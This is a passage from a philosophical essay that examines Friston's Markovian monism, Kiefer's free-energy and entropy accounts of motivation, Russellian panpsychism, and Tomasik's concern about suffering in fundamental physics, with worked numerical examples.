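They point out that we can describe a thing's internal states in two ways, by the probabilities of the states themselves or by the beliefs about the outside that the theory assigns to them. Each description has its own measure of distance. If the wall in the two-room example warms by 1 degree and stays there, the likely temperatures of this room shift by 0.25 degrees, or 0.35 of their standard deviation. The belief about next door shifts by 0.5 degrees, or 0.71 of its standard deviation. So the same change is twice as large when we measure it in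 beliefs.

Friston and colleagues call their view Markovian monism. It holds that there is fundamentally only one kind of thing and one kind of irreducible property, and that if a system with a Markov blanket has mental properties, it has them partly because of the blanket. They argue for the first claim by noting that we can translate a system's physical description into a description of beliefs and back, so the beliefs require nothing beyond the physical states. The second claim is conditional, so it would be true of a pebble that had no mental properties.

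Friston and colleagues decline to infer minds from the two descriptions. They say we can map a thing's internal states to beliefs, but we can do something similar for Dennett's lectern. They also consider several theories on which mind, or something close to it, is a basic part of reality. These theories would require everything with a blanket to really represent probabilities, and some would give single-celled organisms minds. Friston and colleagues prefer physicalism, though they admit they can't rule out the alternatives. Their point about single cells will not persuade Levin, who would accept that single cells have minds.

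On their view, consciousness is a vague concept, like that of a heap. Just as no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, no small addition turns an unconscious system into a conscious one. Consciousness, like agency, can still be entirely absent from some systems even though it has no sharp boundary.

Beni (2021), in *A critical analysis of Markovian monism*, objects that Markov blankets belong to scientific models, and that we can't draw metaphysical conclusions from a model. This objection is strongest against the second claim, because Friston and colleagues largely assume that blankets matter for understanding the mind, and the mathematics would be the same if blankets didn't matter.

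Friston and colleagues offer some support by comparing their account with Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which lists five features that it says every experience has, such as being unified and definite. They find a counterpart of all five in the mathematics of Markov blankets. But a pebble can have a Markov blanket too, so either pebbles have the essential features of experience or these counterparts are too weak to show that something has experiences. Friston and colleagues accept that a theory of consciousness needs further conditions.

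### Inference about one's own future

The main further condition Friston proposes is inference about the future. He has argued that a mind arises when a system infers the consequences of actions it could take, and that consciousness is nothing more than this inference. A ball in flight doesn't meet this condition, because it has no options to compare.

One way to measure how far ahead a system looks is how long its starting conditions affect it before it returns to its steady state. Friston and colleagues suggest that this time is short for a protozoan and long for a person. But a long time doesn't imply planning, since a granite hill a kilometre across would take centuries to lose its internal heat. Friston and colleagues also mention a distinction they think may be better, between models that follow a single course into the future and models that compare several possible courses, each depending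 on what the system does.

By that standard, even the "strange" particles that look as if they infer their own actions can lack a mind. Watt's governor, for example, is a strange particle that never compares two ways of moving the valve. A chess program does compare possible futures, which suggests that this isn't enough for consciousness. Friston could reply that the program's inferences don't concern its own continued existence. Requiring such comparisons may also be too strict, since an animal could feel pain without considering what to do about it. The requirement is more plausible as a condition for self-consciousness than for having any experience.

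### When physical energy encodes a belief

Fields's example of the proton and the electron conflated physical energy with variational free energy. In *Psychophysical identity and free energy*, Kiefer (2020) considers systems in which the two do correspond, because thermodynamic free energy directly encodes variational free energy.

Suppose a tiny switch in a nerve cell represents whether it is raining, and heat keeps knocking it between its two positions. At 300 kelvin, the switch will spend 90% of its time in the "rain" position if that position has 9.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules less energy than the other. If the evidence makes rain 90% likely, the switch's behaviour matches the evidence. Now suppose something makes the switch spend half its time in each position. This is both an error in the belief and a departure from thermal equilibrium. The switch's variational free energy is then 0.51 above its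 minimum, and its thermodynamic free energy is 0.51 kT above its minimum, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.

A laptop could instead store the belief as the number 0.9. If it stored 0.5 by mistake, its memory need not be further from thermal equilibrium. So the identity is an assumption about how a system works. Kiefer says that for the brain, it requires a stochastic population code, in which the random variation of many neurons represents uncertainty. In *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, Wiese and Friston (2021) likewise distinguish the probabilities of a system's states from the probabilities those states represent. The two match in the switch only because we chose its energies to fit the weather, and the same switch with the same energies could equally represent a biased coin.

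In the recorded talk *Entropic motivation and the roots of agency*, Kiefer supports the identity with a method from the philosopher David Lewis. We replace the names of the states in an advanced theory of the brain, and in our everyday psychology, with variables. If the two theories then have the same structure, we can conclude that everyday psychology was already about brain states. The argument is reasonable for people because we have a psychology of people that nobody derived from neuroscience. But we have no separate psychology of balls, and if we write one by relabelling the ball's mechanics, the structures will match only because we copied one from the other.

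### Is a tendency towards disorder a motive?

In the same talk, Kiefer argues that motivation is partly a physical tendency for entropy to increase. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) gives the example of a fire. Someone who builds a fire doesn't create its energy, but arranges kindling and logs so that the burning can spread. Kiefer thinks of living things as fires with far more elaborate constraints. The constraints store knowledge, and the tendency towards higher entropy drives the movement. From this he argues that present AI systems lack motivation of their own, because digital computers suppress the random fluctuations that living things exploit. He says the argument is about agency and value, not sentience.

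Kiefer himself raises the most serious objection, which is that being motivated means wanting something, while maximising entropy sounds like merely producing heat. He answers that some activity, such as a well-fed cat playing with its prey, has no purpose beyond itself, and he suggests defining motivation as movement that comes from within. But he concedes that play always has passing goals, and a stone giving off heat lacks even those.

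He also cites research on agents that seek variety. One such agent maximises its empowerment, which measures how much its actions A determine the states S that follow:

empowerment = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the entropy of the resulting states, and H(S|A) is the entropy that remains once we know the action. Strictly, empowerment is the highest value of H(S) − H(S|A) over all ways of choosing actions. Suppose one person can choose between four unlocked doors and picks each equally often, while a crowd pushes another person through one of the doors at random. The entropy of where they end up is 2 bits in both cases, but the first person has 2 bits of empowerment and the second has none. The first person looks motivated because their choice determines the result. Heat spreading through a stone is like the second person, since it produces entropy without any control.

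Kiefer's claim is about entropy *under constraints*, so he can agree that the link matters. But the link then accounts for most of the difference between motivated systems and others. Kiefer admits that his account of life and agency "seems to rule nothing out", because every physical system has spontaneous fluctuations. He replies that a computer's microscopic parts can be active without forming an agent at the scale of the program. A pebble's microscopic parts could likewise be active without the pebble being an agent. An orbiting planet is even harder to classify. It has kinetic energy, which Kiefer equates with life in its most basic sense, but without friction its orbit produces no entropy.

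### Why panpsychists don't need goals

The usual argument for panpsychism starts from the limits of physical description rather than from agency. Physicists describe matter by what it does. Mass, for example, is resistance to acceleration, and charge determines how things attract and repel each other. Bertrand Russell pointed out in the 1920s that such descriptions leave open what matter is like in itself. Our own experience seems to be the only thing we know as it is in itself. Some panpsychists therefore suggest that all matter is, in itself, a very simple form of experience.

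This argument doesn't mention goals, and it would apply just as well in a universe whose laws had no Lagrangian. An electron could have a faint experience without wanting anything, so proving panpsychism wouldn't show that planets have goals.

Friston and colleagues set panpsychism aside as a form of dualism because they think it adds mental properties to physical ones. Many panpsychists who follow Russell would reject that description, since they think experience is what the physical properties are in themselves. Their main difficulty is explaining how the tiny experiences of many particles could combine into one person's experience.

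### Tomasik's concern for atoms

Brian Tomasik reaches panpsychism by a route closer to Levin's. His essay *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*, on the website Reducing Suffering, treats consciousness and suffering as matters of degree that depend on what a system does. A hand pulls back from a hot stove, and two protons placed close together also move apart. The reflex is vastly more complicated, but Tomasik sees no clear point at which a process becomes too simple to matter. He accepts that the same reasoning implies that there are traces of life and beauty everywhere.

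His other main reason for concern is the number of atoms. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, and Earth has about 10¹⁰ people. If each atom had 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience, together the atoms would have as much as all of humanity. Physical processes may also continue for inconceivably longer than intelligent life, as fluctuations in empty space, though Tomasik notes that some physicists doubt those fluctuations will occur.

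Tomasik describes his concern for physics as "very weak but nonzero", and he does not set his priorities by the large numbers alone. He suggests spending perhaps 10% of his resources on higher animals, 25% on insects and similar creatures, 40% on future digital minds and 25% on the most speculative possibilities, including physics. One reason for caution is that expected values depend on the choice of unit. If we give equal weight to a moral view on which all atoms together matter a million times as much as all people, and to another on which the reverse is true, the result depends on whose value we fix at 1. Fixing the value of people at 1 gives the atoms an expected value of about 500,000, while fixing the value of the atoms at 1 gives people that expected value instead. Tomasik thinks that panpsychism is a moral attitude rather than a fact, so no fact settles which unit is right. He also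 distrusts arguments in which a tiny chance of something enormous outweighs everything else, because people can invent any number of them.

Even if atoms have experiences, it is unclear which experiences would be bad. Tomasik suggests that any net force on a particle might indicate dissatisfaction with its present state. By that rule, a ball in flight would be dissatisfied in Newton's physics, where gravity pulls on it, but not in Einstein's, where no force acts on a freely falling body. Least action doesn't settle the question, since nothing in the motion shows whether a particle wants less action or more. Tomasik thinks happiness in physics is about as likely to outweigh suffering as to be outweighed by it.

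Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, agrees that we can't definitively rule out suffering in bacteria or fundamental physics, and that common sense is a poor guide. But being unable to rule it out doesn't make it likely, and he thinks there are reasons to doubt that suffering is so widespread.

### Can a property of everything make a moral difference?

If everything has moral standing because it obeys a variational principle, that standing gives us no reason to save a child rather than a stone. The philosopher Keith Ward made a related point about materialism when he said that if people were only complicated mechanisms, he would respect them no more than atoms.

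Tomasik replies that a person deserves far more concern than an atom because a person is vastly more complex. The general form of this reply is sound. A property that everything shares can make a moral difference if some things have much more of it than others, just as everything has a temperature but only some things are hot enough to burn us.

The least-action principle doesn't distinguish degrees of mind or moral standing, because the path of a stone is no less stationary than the path of a person. A gradualist has to measure something else, such as how well a system gets around obstacles or how much it can suffer, and an atom might score exactly zero. *If Matter Matters*, an essay that Tomasik cites, concludes that electrons don't warrant moral consideration even if panpsychism is true.

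Adding up atoms can't explain the difference between people and stones either. Seventy litres of water contain about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, roughly as many as a 70 kg person. Tomasik suggests counting whole systems as well as their parts, which lets the person matter more than the water. If each atom counted for 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person, the atoms in the water would together count for 7 × 10⁻⁴³ of a person, too little to affect any everyday choice.
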